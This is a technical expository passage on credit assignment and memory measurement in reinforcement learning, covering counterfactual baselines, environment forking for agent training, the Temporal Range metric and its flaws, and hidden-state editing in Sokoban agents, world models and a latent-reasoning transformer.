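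*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a football match. Alice, who is new in town, plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and wins the match for them. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and Alice expected an even match, so her baseline was 0. An ordinary policy gradient credits all her actions with +1, including her mistakes. If teams with Megan win 90% of their matches, a baseline that takes her skill into account is 0.8, and Alice's credit falls to 0.2.

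The method therefore subtracts a baseline V(s_t, Φ_t), where Φ_t is information that became available only after the action and must not have been influenced by it. If Φ_t included the final score, the baseline would subtract the effect of Alice's good passes, and she would learn nothing from them. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when Φ_t meets this requirement, the policy gradient remains correct on average and the estimated advantage is no noisier than with an ordinary baseline.

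Li, Lee and Bareinboim built a small test of the same distinction. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, and on the luck branch a coin flip does. An agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average on either branch, so the ordinary advantage of the first action is 0 whichever branch it selects. But in a successful run on the skill branch, the first action made it possible for the last action to determine the reward.

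To capture this, they take a completed run, replace various subsets of its actions with new samples from the policy, and simulate what follows. They then divide the change in return among the actions using the Shapley value, the same averaging rule used to split the sepsis effect between clinician and AI. Of the methods they compared, only this one gave the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. This method and the ordinary advantage both correctly gave the last action on the luck branch zero credit.

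Working from a single run again requires an assumption about luck. Li, Lee and Bareinboim assume that the noise is independent whenever the state or action differs. Under this assumption, if two treatments each save half of all patients, a patient who died after one would have had a 50% chance of surviving with the other. Under the ordering assumption behind the sepsis estimate, that chance can be 0. The choice of assumption matters a great deal for explaining one patient's death, but it hardly matters for training, because Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that their redistributed rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

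### Memory length and credit length

Ni and colleagues separate remembering from credit assignment by defining a credit assignment length alongside their memory length. The credit assignment length at a given point is the smallest number of steps after which the best action has earned more reward than any worse one. For a whole task, it is the longest such delay that the best policy encounters.

In their passive T-maze, where the sign is visible at the start, the agent receives a small penalty as soon as it fails to move towards the junction, so the credit length is only 1. In the active version, the first step towards the hidden sign brings a reward only at the end, so the memory length and the credit length both span the whole run. By their estimates, Bakker's original T-maze also required both long memory and long-range credit assignment, so success there couldn't show which ability a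 new architecture had improved.

By these measures, the transformers in the 2023 experiments improved memory but not long-term credit assignment. At 250 steps, LSTMs did worse than the best memoryless policy even in the passive maze. In the active maze, the transformers that failed at 250 steps still reached the junction, so exploration wasn't the obstacle. Transformers did somewhat better than LSTMs at credit lengths of around 100, and extra layers helped at that range but not beyond it.

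Those networks were small and used an architecture from 2019, and later work has made some progress. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) reports that transformers assign long-term credit better when demonstrations mark which past event each decision depends on. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) uses both mazes to test agents that learn what to keep in memory. On the passive maze, these agents quickly matched the returns of an idealised baseline.

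*Memo* (2025) argues that attention makes credit assignment more efficient than recurrent summaries do, because a later error can directly adjust an earlier memory. That argument concerns how a network learns what to store, which isn't quite what the active maze tests. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a transformer agent often failed in a T-maze with many corridors, even when the whole run fitted in its context. The agent did well on a task with regular rewards, and the paper suggests instability under sparse rewards as a possible reason for the failures.

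### Forking a software agent's environment

Language-model agents commonly train on a single success-or-failure signal per run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for such agents, notes that runs now last from 10 to over 100 turns. It gives the example of a failed run in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. A popular algorithm, GRPO, has the agent attempt each task several times and scores each attempt against the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, every step in those two gets +0.75 and every step in the other six gets −0.25.

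Software tasks offer a way out, because a computer can save and restore the whole environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use this during training. (The same operation can also diagnose failures, which is a separate use.) From each finished run they choose up to four turns, favouring those where the model was uncertain and those where it edited files or ran commands. At each chosen turn they restore the environment, have the model take a *different* action, and let it continue to the end. The credit for the original action is

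original outcome − outcome of the fork

Passing the hidden tests scores 1 and failing scores 0, so the credit is 1, 0 or −1. The other turns keep their GRPO score.

On average, this measures the value of the chosen action minus the value of the alternatives, which is not quite the advantage. Suppose the model takes an action 80% of the time and succeeds in 70% of runs after it, but in only 20% after any alternative. The state's value is 0.6, so the action's advantage is 0.1. The fork compares the action with the alternatives alone and gives 0.5 on average. The fork's result is closer to what people usually mean when they say an action made a difference.

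In one of the published cases, the agent had to fix a numerical precision bug in a scientific library. It read the test file at turn 3, noticed the relevant tolerance constant, changed one line at turn 7 and submitted a correct fix at turn 11. In the fork, the agent opened the documentation at turn 3 instead, never found the right tolerance and failed. Reading the test file therefore received a credit of 1 − 0 = 1.

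That explanation is plausible, but one fork is weak evidence for it. If the agent had an even chance of success after either action, the fork of a successful run would still fail half the time, and the original action would then get full credit by chance. Li, Wang and colleagues say that a single pair of runs doesn't establish what an action caused. Training can tolerate such errors because they largely average out over about 96,000 forks.

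Forking seems to help. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 36.4% to 41.7%. Gains on two other benchmarks were nearly five points. Forking used 71% more computing time, but when the researchers gave ordinary GRPO the same time on the same hardware, it reached only 36.7%.

A smaller experiment tested whether the gain came from credit assignment or from finding better solutions in the forks. Replacing the original run with the fork whenever the fork did better gave 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for using the difference as credit and 33.3% for no forks. So most of the benefit seems to come from credit assignment. But this benefit depends on reliable restoration with little overhead. In a one-seed test, the advantage over GRPO disappeared somewhere between two and four times the normal replay overhead.

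Many agents can't go back at all, for instance after sending an email. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get a score for each step without any new runs by comparing the model after reinforcement learning with the reference model it started from:

A(s, a) = β log[π_trained(a | s) / π_reference(a | s)]

The constant β sets how strongly training penalised departures from the reference model. An action's score is positive if training made the action more likely and negative if training made it less likely. The equation is exact only if training reached the best possible policy under that penalty. If the two models are too far apart, the ratio mostly reflects general differences between them. Even so, the score located the faulty step in failed runs of multi-agent systems almost as accurately as a method trained for that purpose.

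### The same credit for different memories

Suppose two networks solve the T-maze and choose every action with the same probabilities, but store the sign in different parts of their hidden states. Their values, advantages and hindsight ratios are identical at every step, because these depend only on behaviour and reward. Reward data therefore cannot show where either network stores the sign.

Averaging also hides differences between individual runs. If an agent turns north because it remembered the sign in half the runs and because of a lucky guess in the other half, a credit score that pools those runs gives both turns the same number. Forks come closer to assigning credit within a single run, but they replace an action and don't show what inside the agent produced the original one.

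## Measuring with derivatives how far back a policy looks

Differentiating the network that chose an action shows which earlier observations shaped that action, whereas credit scores describe what the action earned. Let x_t be the observation at step t and y_s the network's output at a later step s, such as the scores from which it picks an action. The derivative ∂y_s/∂x_t is the change in y_s per unit of change in x_t, for a very small change in x_t with all other observations held fixed. If an observation has four numbers and the network scores two possible actions, the derivative is a two-by-four table called a Jacobian. Its overall size, or norm, is usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

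In a recurrent network, x_t can reach y_s only through the hidden states in between, so the chain rule gives a product:

∂y_s/∂x_t = (∂y_s/∂h_s)(∂h_s/∂h_{s−1}) ⋯ (∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t)(∂h_t/∂x_t)

Backpropagation through time evaluates this product from the output end. It starts with ∂y_s/∂h_s, multiplies by one step-to-step derivative at a time, and obtains the derivative for each earlier observation along the way. Recurrent networks learn by the same procedure, with a training error in place of y_s, so standard software can do it. (Run forwards, the chain predicts how a small edit to the hidden state will spread, which is how *Compact but Moving* (2026) uses it.)

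### Why the product shrinks or grows

The product contains s − t step-to-step factors. Factors of 0.9 shrink it, as in the corridor's fading memory, while fifty factors of 1.1 would multiply to 117. The real factors are matrices, but they behave similarly. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) gives a condition based on the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weights, which is roughly how much they scale a signal per step over many steps. In a linear network, the product must vanish over long gaps if this eigenvalue is below 1, and it can explode only if the eigenvalue is above 1. Common activation functions such as tanh have slopes of at most 1, which shrinks the product further.

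Some architectures counteract this. The memory units in LSTMs and in the similar gated recurrent units (GRUs) help preserve derivatives, as *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) explains. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) tested a newer design on images fed in one pixel at a time. In the trained network, the norm of the state-to-state derivative changed by only about 6% over 783 steps. A comparison of two architectures by their derivatives therefore partly reflects how well each one preserves them.

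### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce all these derivatives to one number. For a window of T steps, they first give each observation a weight, the average size of its effect on all later outputs:

w_t = [1/(T − t)] × Σ_{s=t+1}^{T} ‖∂y_s/∂x_t‖

Temporal Range is then the average lag, counted back from the end of the window, with these weights:

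range = Σ w_t (T − t) / Σ w_t

If the observation one step before the end has weight 3, the observation nine steps before the end has weight 1, and all others have weight 0, the range is (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3 steps.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues first derive this formula for a linear map, where a single final output is a sum of matrices times observations, y = Σ B_t x_t. They require two things of any reasonable score. If the output depends on just one observation, k steps back, the score must be k. If two maps use different observations, the score of their sum must be the average of their scores, weighted by the maps' magnitudes. Any linear map is a sum of single-observation maps, so only one formula meets both requirements, Σ‖B_t‖(T − t) / Σ‖B_t‖. For a nonlinear policy, they apply the same formula to its derivatives, which describe the best linear approximation near one rollout.

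The score doesn't depend on units. Doubling every action score doubles every weight, and the factor cancels. A common factor also cancels if an experimenter relabels all observations from metres to centimetres, but not necessarily if they feed the larger numbers into an unchanged network, because the network would then compute something else.

### What the experiments found

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, a GRU, Long Expressive Memory (LEM, a recurrent network for long sequences) and LinOSS, a state-space model built from oscillators. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and it needs only the current observation to do so. Stateless CartPole hides the positions, so the agent has to combine several observations, and a third version adds noise. In Repeat First, the agent has to recall an early value later in the run,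 and in Copy-k it has to reproduce the observation from exactly k steps ago.

They checked the derivatives with a window ablation. At every step, they rebuilt the hidden state from only the last m observations, with m between 1 and 64, and let the agent act on it. This is a sustained intervention on memory, and the environment responds to the agent's resulting actions. The table lists the Temporal Range, followed in brackets by the window m that gave the highest return.

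| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 (4) | 1.9 (1) | 9.6 (1) | 12.4 (64) |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5 (8) | 4.4 (8) | 13.7 (16) | 12.5 (16) |
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 12.3 (16) | 9.8 (16) | 15.3 (16) | 14.2 (8) |
| Repeat First | 17.8 (1) | 3.7 (8) | 12.5 (16) | 21.2 (16) |
| Copy-1 | 10.6 (4) | 8.4 (2) | 12.3 (2) | 11.1 (4) |
| Copy-3 | 12.1 (16) | 7.9 (8) | 17.3 (4) | 13.3 (4) |
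| Copy-5 | 15.1 (8) | 10.5 (8) | 17.3 (8) | 14.7 (8) |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 (16) | 12.2 (16) | 15.9 (16) | 16.7 (16) |

Hiding the positions raised the range for three of the networks and hardly changed it for LinOSS. In the paper's table, only the GRU's range stays small in fully observed control, although the paper concludes that the range stays small in that setting generally.

The window ablation does better on the copying tasks. Copying from k steps back takes k + 1 observations. For k = 5 and k = 10, all four networks did best with the smallest tested window that was long enough. For k = 1, the GRU and the LSTM needed only two observations, yet the ranges for Copy-1 lie between 8.4 and 12.3.

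Ablation has its own weakness, because a network trained on full histories may perform poorly on a short one. LEM performed worse on CartPole when it had only the current observation, even though that observation was sufficient for the task. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar situation, which seems right.

### Checking Copy-k by hand

LEM and LinOSS get a range of around ten on a one-step task. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute these high scores to slowly changing components in the networks, but the formula itself is at least partly responsible.

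Consider a perfect copier, with y_s = x_{s−k} at every step. Each observation affects exactly one later output, with a derivative of size 1, so averaging over the T − t later outputs gives it a weight of 1/(T − t). Multiplying this weight by the lag gives 1, for each of the T − k observations that the agent copies within the window. Therefore

range = (T − k) / [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1)]

For T = 10 and k = 1, this is 9/2.83, or about 3.2, when it should be 1. With the 32-step window in the paper's list of settings, the same copier scores 7.7. With a window of 100 it would score 19.1, though it never looks back more than one step.

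The error comes from counting the lag from the end of the window. When the first observation changes the second output, the formula gives a lookback of 31 steps instead of one.

The paper's appendix proves that the range for Copy-k is exactly k, but only for a copier whose outputs are all zero until the last step. In that case one observation has all the weight, so the average is its lag. This proof is correct, and so are the uniqueness proofs, which also assume a single final output. None of them covers the main definition, which averages over all later outputs.

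With T = 32, a perfect copier would score 7.7, 11.5, 13.9 and 18.4 for k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. LEM's scores of 10.6, 12.1, 15.1 and 16.6 are much closer to these than to k. The paper reports a calibration error of 9.65 steps for LEM on Copy-1, but even a perfect copier would have an error of 6.7. Some of the GRU's results remain puzzling. For example, its score of 1.9 on CartPole is below 7.7, the lowest score the definition allows for a policy that looks back the same way at every step of a 32-step window.

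The score can still rank policies over the same window, because a perfect copier with a larger k still scores higher, but it isn't a number of steps. Counting each lag from the affected output's own step, as s − t, would fix this, and the copier would then score k for any window length. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025), where the axioms originated, does the equivalent for graphs. It measures distances from each output's own position, then averages over outputs. *Sessa* (2026), which studies memory in sequence models, also counts lag from each output.

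The same problem explains why most scores clustered around 16 when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues weighted each observation by its largest effect instead of its average effect. If the previous observation always matters most, and equally at every step, then all observations have the same weight, and the score is the average of the lags from 1 to 31, which is 16. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest instead that the largest derivative tends to be similar across tasks.

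The definition also leaves out the effect of each observation on the action at the same step. A CartPole policy that got 99% of its sensitivity from the current observation and 1% from the one before would score 7.7, the same as a policy that ignored the current observation. A range of ten on CartPole therefore doesn't show that the agent depends heavily on its history.

### Range and reward

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that a long range does not imply a high reward. On Copy-3, the LSTM had a range of 17.3 and a normalised return of 0.39, while the GRU had a range of 7.9 and a return of 0.95. They argue that a long range is often necessary but not sufficient when observations are incomplete or noisy, and may be unnecessary but harmless when the current observation is enough. If an agent has a long range and does well on a task where the current observation is enough, they suggest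 simplifying the agent. If it has a short range and does badly on a partially observed task, they suggest giving it more memory.

Calling this harmless may be too generous. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with seven kinds of memory on ten games, each in a fully observed and a partially observed version. In the fully observed version, the current screen contains everything relevant, so earlier screens should not affect the agent's estimate of its future return. The paper differentiated each run's final value estimate with respect to every screen, including the current one, and divided each result by the total to get that screen's share. The first two-thirds of the run still had a substantial share in every game, an effect the paper calls value smearing.

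In example runs, they then added noise to a single earlier screen, which changed the agent's preferred actions well afterwards. Shuffling the first few screens had the same effect. Old, irrelevant observations therefore did influence the agent, and a single unusual one could disrupt its later choices.

An experiment with truncated memory provides similar evidence. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues computed the range in a small LEM network and used it to choose a window for a larger one. On Copy-10, the larger network scored 0.56 with its memory running continuously, 0.98 when they rebuilt its memory from the last 18 observations, and 0.05 when they used only the last 9. They take this as support for the recommended window. But the task needs 11 observations, so a window of 9 had to fail, and any window of 11 or more might have worked. The large improvement from forgetting is more interesting,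 because it suggests that older history was hurting performance.

The paper also proposes a LEM network as a stand-in when the real policy can't be differentiated. The results in its table are evidence against doing this. On CartPole, LEM and the GRU earned almost the same return (0.99 and 1.00), but their ranges were 9.9 and 1.9, so the stand-in could easily use its memory quite differently from the agent of interest.

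### What derivatives miss

A derivative can be close to zero because a memory works well. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* (El Hihi and Bengio) points out that a network stores information reliably by staying near a stable state, where small disturbances die out. The step-to-step derivatives there are below 1, so their product, the derivative across many steps, soon approaches zero.

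For example, suppose a memory follows m_{t+1} = tanh(2m_t). It settles at about +0.96 or −0.96 and stays there indefinitely, so an observation that sets its sign can determine an action any number of steps later. But the slope at either value is about 0.17, so the derivative over 20 steps is below 10^−15, compared with 0.12 for the fading memory in the corridor.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found this kind of gap in trained LSTMs. They generated sequences of 100 steps of noise, added a signal to some of the steps or subtracted it from them, and trained the network to tell whether the signal had been added or subtracted. When the signal lay between steps 30 and 70, the network was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used those steps. Yet the overlap between the largest derivatives and the signal,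 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.000. A modified LSTM with a direct path to earlier inputs reached 0.124. That is still low, so the measure is harsh, but the ordinary LSTM's derivatives missed the steps it had used.

Derivatives also miss abrupt switches in behavior. If an agent turns north whenever an early sensor reading is above 0.5, the derivative at a reading of 0.8 is zero, although a reading of 0.4 would have reversed the turn. Averaging over more rollouts helps only if some of them have readings close to 0.5.

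Finally, the derivative holds later observations fixed, so it measures only direct effects and omits any that pass through the environment. For the agent that stored the signal in its location in the Frozen T-Maze, the derivative of the final turn with respect to the signal would be almost zero, because the calculation holds the location fixed.

Differentiating through the simulator as well as the policy would include this route, but the results are often unusable. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) tried it with a simulated walking robot, and the variance of the derivatives grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging over N samples reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so long runs would need impractically many samples. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead estimates Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which runs from nearly identical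 states separate under a trained policy. These include the environment's response, but they measure the sensitivity of the whole system and don't identify which observation led to a particular action.

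## Editing the hidden state of recurrent networks

Researchers can avoid many of these limits of derivatives by making a large change instead. They overwrite part of a network's hidden state while it runs and compare the result with an unedited run. They can make the edit once or repeat it at every step, and the result can depend on which they choose.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there and the level may become unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have an 8-by-8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. On the harder ones, a careless early push can make the level unsolvable many moves before the problem becomes apparent.

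Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays the game with a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a 2019 architecture. A convolutional LSTM's memory is laid out like the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each square and updates them using mostly information from that square and its neighbours. The network has three such layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, with each run-through called a tick. It carries its hidden state from tick to tick and from move to move.

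Nothing in this design forces the network to plan. It has no built-in simulator of the game, and it learned through reinforcement learning.

Bush and colleagues used probes to look for plans. For each square, one probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off it, or that this will never happen. Another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or that it never will. Each probe reads only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer.

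Both probes did far better than probes that read the raw board. Letting the two probes also read neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in another DRC. Their box probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

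### Repeated edits and single edits

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. To try to make it take the long one, they added the probe's weights to the hidden state. Adding the weights for "never" at a square raises the probe's score for "never" there, so they added those weights along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the appropriate direction.

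The routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. Each half had 200 levels, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with weights from untrained probes, scaled to about the same size. The table gives the success rates.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
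|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly did better than the random ones, but the random probes still succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions, and their results varied a lot from probe to probe. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route sometimes steers the agent away from it. The layer 3 result is the most convincing of the box results, because random edits there almost never worked.

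The researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, and repeated the direction edit until the agent had stepped onto the square or pushed the box off it. The experiment therefore shows that the edited representations steer the agent while the edits continue, but not that a plan would stay changed after a single edit.

Taufeeque and colleagues instead scored edits at individual time steps, on hard levels from a standard collection. Let h be the activity at a square and p the probe's weights for the desired direction, so that p·h is the probe's score. If the score is below a chosen level α, they make the smallest change that raises it to α:

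h′ = h + p(α − p·h)/‖p‖²

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. With the box probe, the edit changed the next push as intended in 49.3% of cases. Some of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. With the agent probe, the two rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

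Edits to the agent's planned path worked up to 98.8% of the time in one study and 7.1% in the other. The studies differed both in their networks and in what they tested. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited several squares on simple levels where both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the agent's current square, on levels where the alternative move was often bad.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that in most cases where they had imposed a worse plan, the network formed a better one and followed it once the editing stopped. But they could make it keep to one plan when two options were equally good. An edit can thus strongly affect the next push but have little or no effect on how the level ends.

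They suggest that the edit doesn't last because it changes only one square, while the rest of the hidden state still holds the old plan. Another likely reason is that the whole board stays visible in Sokoban, so the network can work out the plan again from what it sees, but an agent that loses the cue in the T-maze can't get it back. A plan that recovers from an edit may therefore have been guiding the agent all along, and only a repeated edit would show this.

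### Time to think

The network's plan changes even while the board stays the same. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan that the probes read from its hidden state came to match the agent's later moves more closely.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that this extra time also helps the agent play, with six "thinking steps" raising its success rate by 4.7%. On levels that the agent solved only with these steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it played without them.

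The agent sometimes takes extra time without being forced to, by walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues compared these loops with other steps at the same point in a level. The plan was less accurate at the start of a loop (a score of 51%, compared with 68% for the other steps), and it improved about 60% faster per step during the loop.

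That is only a correlation, so they also intervened. Whenever the agent was about to walk in a loop, they made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 more steps. This suggests that the loop mattered mostly because it gave the network time.

The loops make it hard to attribute outcomes to actions. They give the agent time for the computation that causes its later success. Without that time, it might push a box too early and lose the level. But the computation leaves no trace in the environment, and the board is the same after the loops as before, so the loops look like wasted moves in a log of the game.

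### How the network stores and extends a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain where the plan comes from. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. The researchers classed 59 channels as path channels, which store planned moves. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value at a square means a box there will go right.

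The network builds a route by spreading these values. To extend a route forward from a box, its weights copy a high value in the "right" channel one square to the right. To extend a route backward from a target, they copy it one square to the left. Weaker weights pass the value to a channel for another direction, which produces a turn. Obstacles add negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

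Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues describe it as searching forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, rejecting bad routes along the way. The 2024 study found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, but it states this conclusion with low confidence. Spreading and erasing routes would fit both observations.

To test whether the path channels carry the plan over time, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared what channels had kept from the previous step, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current board. Clearing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also cleared a random 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

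The researchers also edited channels directly at 10,000 moments of play, counting a success if any alternative move worked. Box channels scored 86.3% and agent channels 53.2%. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but they didn't exclude moments when it was. The channels that hold the next action just before the network outputs it scored highest, at 99.7%. One would expect a high score so close to the output, and this result is the least useful for understanding how an earlier plan led to the move.

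A planned move can also shift from one channel to another before it is carried out. Suppose one box will move down through a square at step 10, and another will move rightward through the same square at step 30. Before step 10, the plan for the second box is in a long-term "right" channel. Once the first box has gone, the plan appears in a short-term "right" channel. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the long-term values fall after the first move for three of the four directions.

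This is attribution drift inside a hidden state, because the planned move stays the same while the channel that holds it changes. Clearing only the short-term channel at step 5 would probably not affect the second box.

### One edit in a world model

It is hard to tell how long a single edit lasts in Sokoban because the network receives the board again at every step. Two studies from 2026 avoided this problem by cutting off the observations. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a world model, here a recurrent network that predicts how two discs move as they bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. The network takes no actions in these tests.

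The network receives the discs' approximate positions and velocities at steps 0 to 4, nothing at steps 5 and 6, and one more observation at step 7. It then predicts 12 more steps unassisted. Its hidden state has 192 numbers, 64 for each disc and 64 shared.

Liu and Chen wanted to edit the hidden state at step 7 so that the network would continue as if one disc had been moving differently. They ran the network on 1,024 examples, then ran it again with one velocity changed in the step-7 observation, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They found the few directions in the 192-dimensional space that best accounted for these differences. They then used a linear formula to calculate how far to move the hidden state along each direction, given the discs' current motion and the requested change in velocity.

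Editing along one or two directions was not enough, but a single edit along four could redirect all 12 predicted steps. The method passed every test in two of three newly trained networks. In the third, it fell short for runs without collisions, where 71% of the edits met all the criteria. Random edits of the same size failed in all three.

When Liu and Chen tried to edit a disc's position instead of its velocity, the predicted trajectories were accurate enough to pass. But the trajectories also passed in the controls, which used a random edit or no edit, so Liu and Chen don't count the position edit as a success.

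Liu and Chen also used the four directions and the formula from step 7, unchanged, at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. At each step, the edit passed in two of the three networks. They estimate that only about 2% to 3% of an edit's strength remains in these directions after one step, so the result does not show that the network keeps its record of velocity there.

### Where the edit goes

In *Compact but Moving*, the same researchers followed the edit through the 12 unassisted steps. Let δ₀ be the edit and J_k the Jacobian of one update of the hidden state. If the edit is small, the difference between the edited and unedited states after k steps should be roughly

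δ_k ≈ J_{k−1} ⋯ J₁ J₀ δ₀

Temporal Range uses the same kind of step-to-step derivatives as these but keeps only the size of their effect on the output, while here the direction matters too. The researchers applied the chain to the four original directions, which gave four transported directions for each step of each run. They measured how much of the actual difference, by squared length, lay in the original directions and how much in the transported ones. The table gives the range across three networks.

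| Steps after the edit | In the original four directions | In the transported four directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–13.7% | 86.9–97.4% |
| 12 | 1.4–10.6% | 87.8–98.3% |

For comparison, four random directions would contain about 2% (4/192) of a random change. The edit had therefore mostly left the original directions within one step. The cue moves in a similar way in the rotating two-number memory, but here the movement also depends on what is happening in the run.

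This resolves the apparent conflict with Liu and Chen's result. The four original directions work well for inserting a new edit at several different steps, but poorly for detecting an edit made one step earlier.

Finding the edit in the transported directions doesn't prove that they carry its effect on the predictions. To test this, the researchers calculated δ_k from the derivatives, added it to the unedited state at step k, and let the network run on from there. They did this for each k from 1 to 10. They defined recovery as

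recovery = (error without an edit − error after the restart) / (error without an edit − error after the original edit)

The errors measure the distance from the future that the network predicts when it actually observes the changed velocity. A recovery of 0 means the restart was no better than leaving the state alone, and 1 means it was as good as the original edit. Across nine other networks, each tested on runs with and without a changed collision, median recovery ranged from 0.74 to 1.03 and was above 0.85 in 17 of the 18 cases.

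As controls, the researchers also tried restarts with the edit reversed, with an edit meant for the other disc, and with a different edit in the same four original directions. Seven of the nine networks passed all the tests, including these. In the other two, the transported edit still worked, but the evidence that its effect was specific was less clear.

The movement also appeared in three LSTMs with 384-number states, where the transported directions contained 94% to 99.7% of the difference and median recovery was between 0.89 and 0.99. These networks needed six directions instead of four. Their test was also easier, because the researchers calculated each edit from the hidden state that the network reached when it observed the changed velocity. The formula for the original networks didn't use that state.

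### When one derivative is not enough

The derivatives were less reliable at predicting the full result of an edit. In another test, the researchers used one derivative, taken at the unedited state, to forecast how the edit would change the next eight predicted positions and velocities. The median error ranged from 19% to 116% of the true change, depending on the network and the type of run. Forecasting no change would give an error of 100%, so in the worst case the derivative was less accurate than assuming the edit had no effect.

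In every network, the error was larger when the edit changed a collision. A slightly different velocity can turn a hit into a miss, and a derivative computed along the unedited run doesn't capture this change.

With changes a tenth as large, the derivatives ranked the effects of 52 directions almost perfectly. The ranking was easier because the researchers had deliberately included some directions with large predicted effects and some with none. Adding up the derivatives at 33 points between the unedited and edited states also recovered the true change almost exactly, as expected from calculus, so the problem was using one derivative for the whole edit.

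The restart test got better results from the same kind of derivative because it used the derivative to predict only the hidden state at the restart. The network then computed everything after that, including any collisions.

### Swapping internal steps in a language model

Some language models also pass a hidden state from step to step while they reason. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a small transformer trained with a method called CODI. Before answering, the model takes six internal steps, each passing on a list of numbers instead of a written word. Unlike a recurrent network, it still has direct access to every earlier step when it answers.

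Liang and Pan trained the model on arithmetic modulo 50. Given three numbers, it multiplies the first two and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1. For 4, 6 and 3, the intermediate result is 25 and the answer is 26, the remainder when 76 is divided by 50. For 5, 2 and 3, the intermediate result is 11 and the answer is 34.

Suppose the model is working on 4, 6 and 3, and an experimenter replaces its activity at one position with activity from a run on 5, 2 and 3. If that position carries the intermediate result to the answer, the answer should change from 26 to 34. Liang and Pan made these swaps at each position, always between problems with the same third number.

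A swap at the marker that opens the internal reasoning changed 98.7% of predictions. It flipped 90.1% of all predictions to the donor's answer and changed some others to a wrong answer that belonged to neither problem. By the fifth internal step, the flip rate had fallen to 0.5%.

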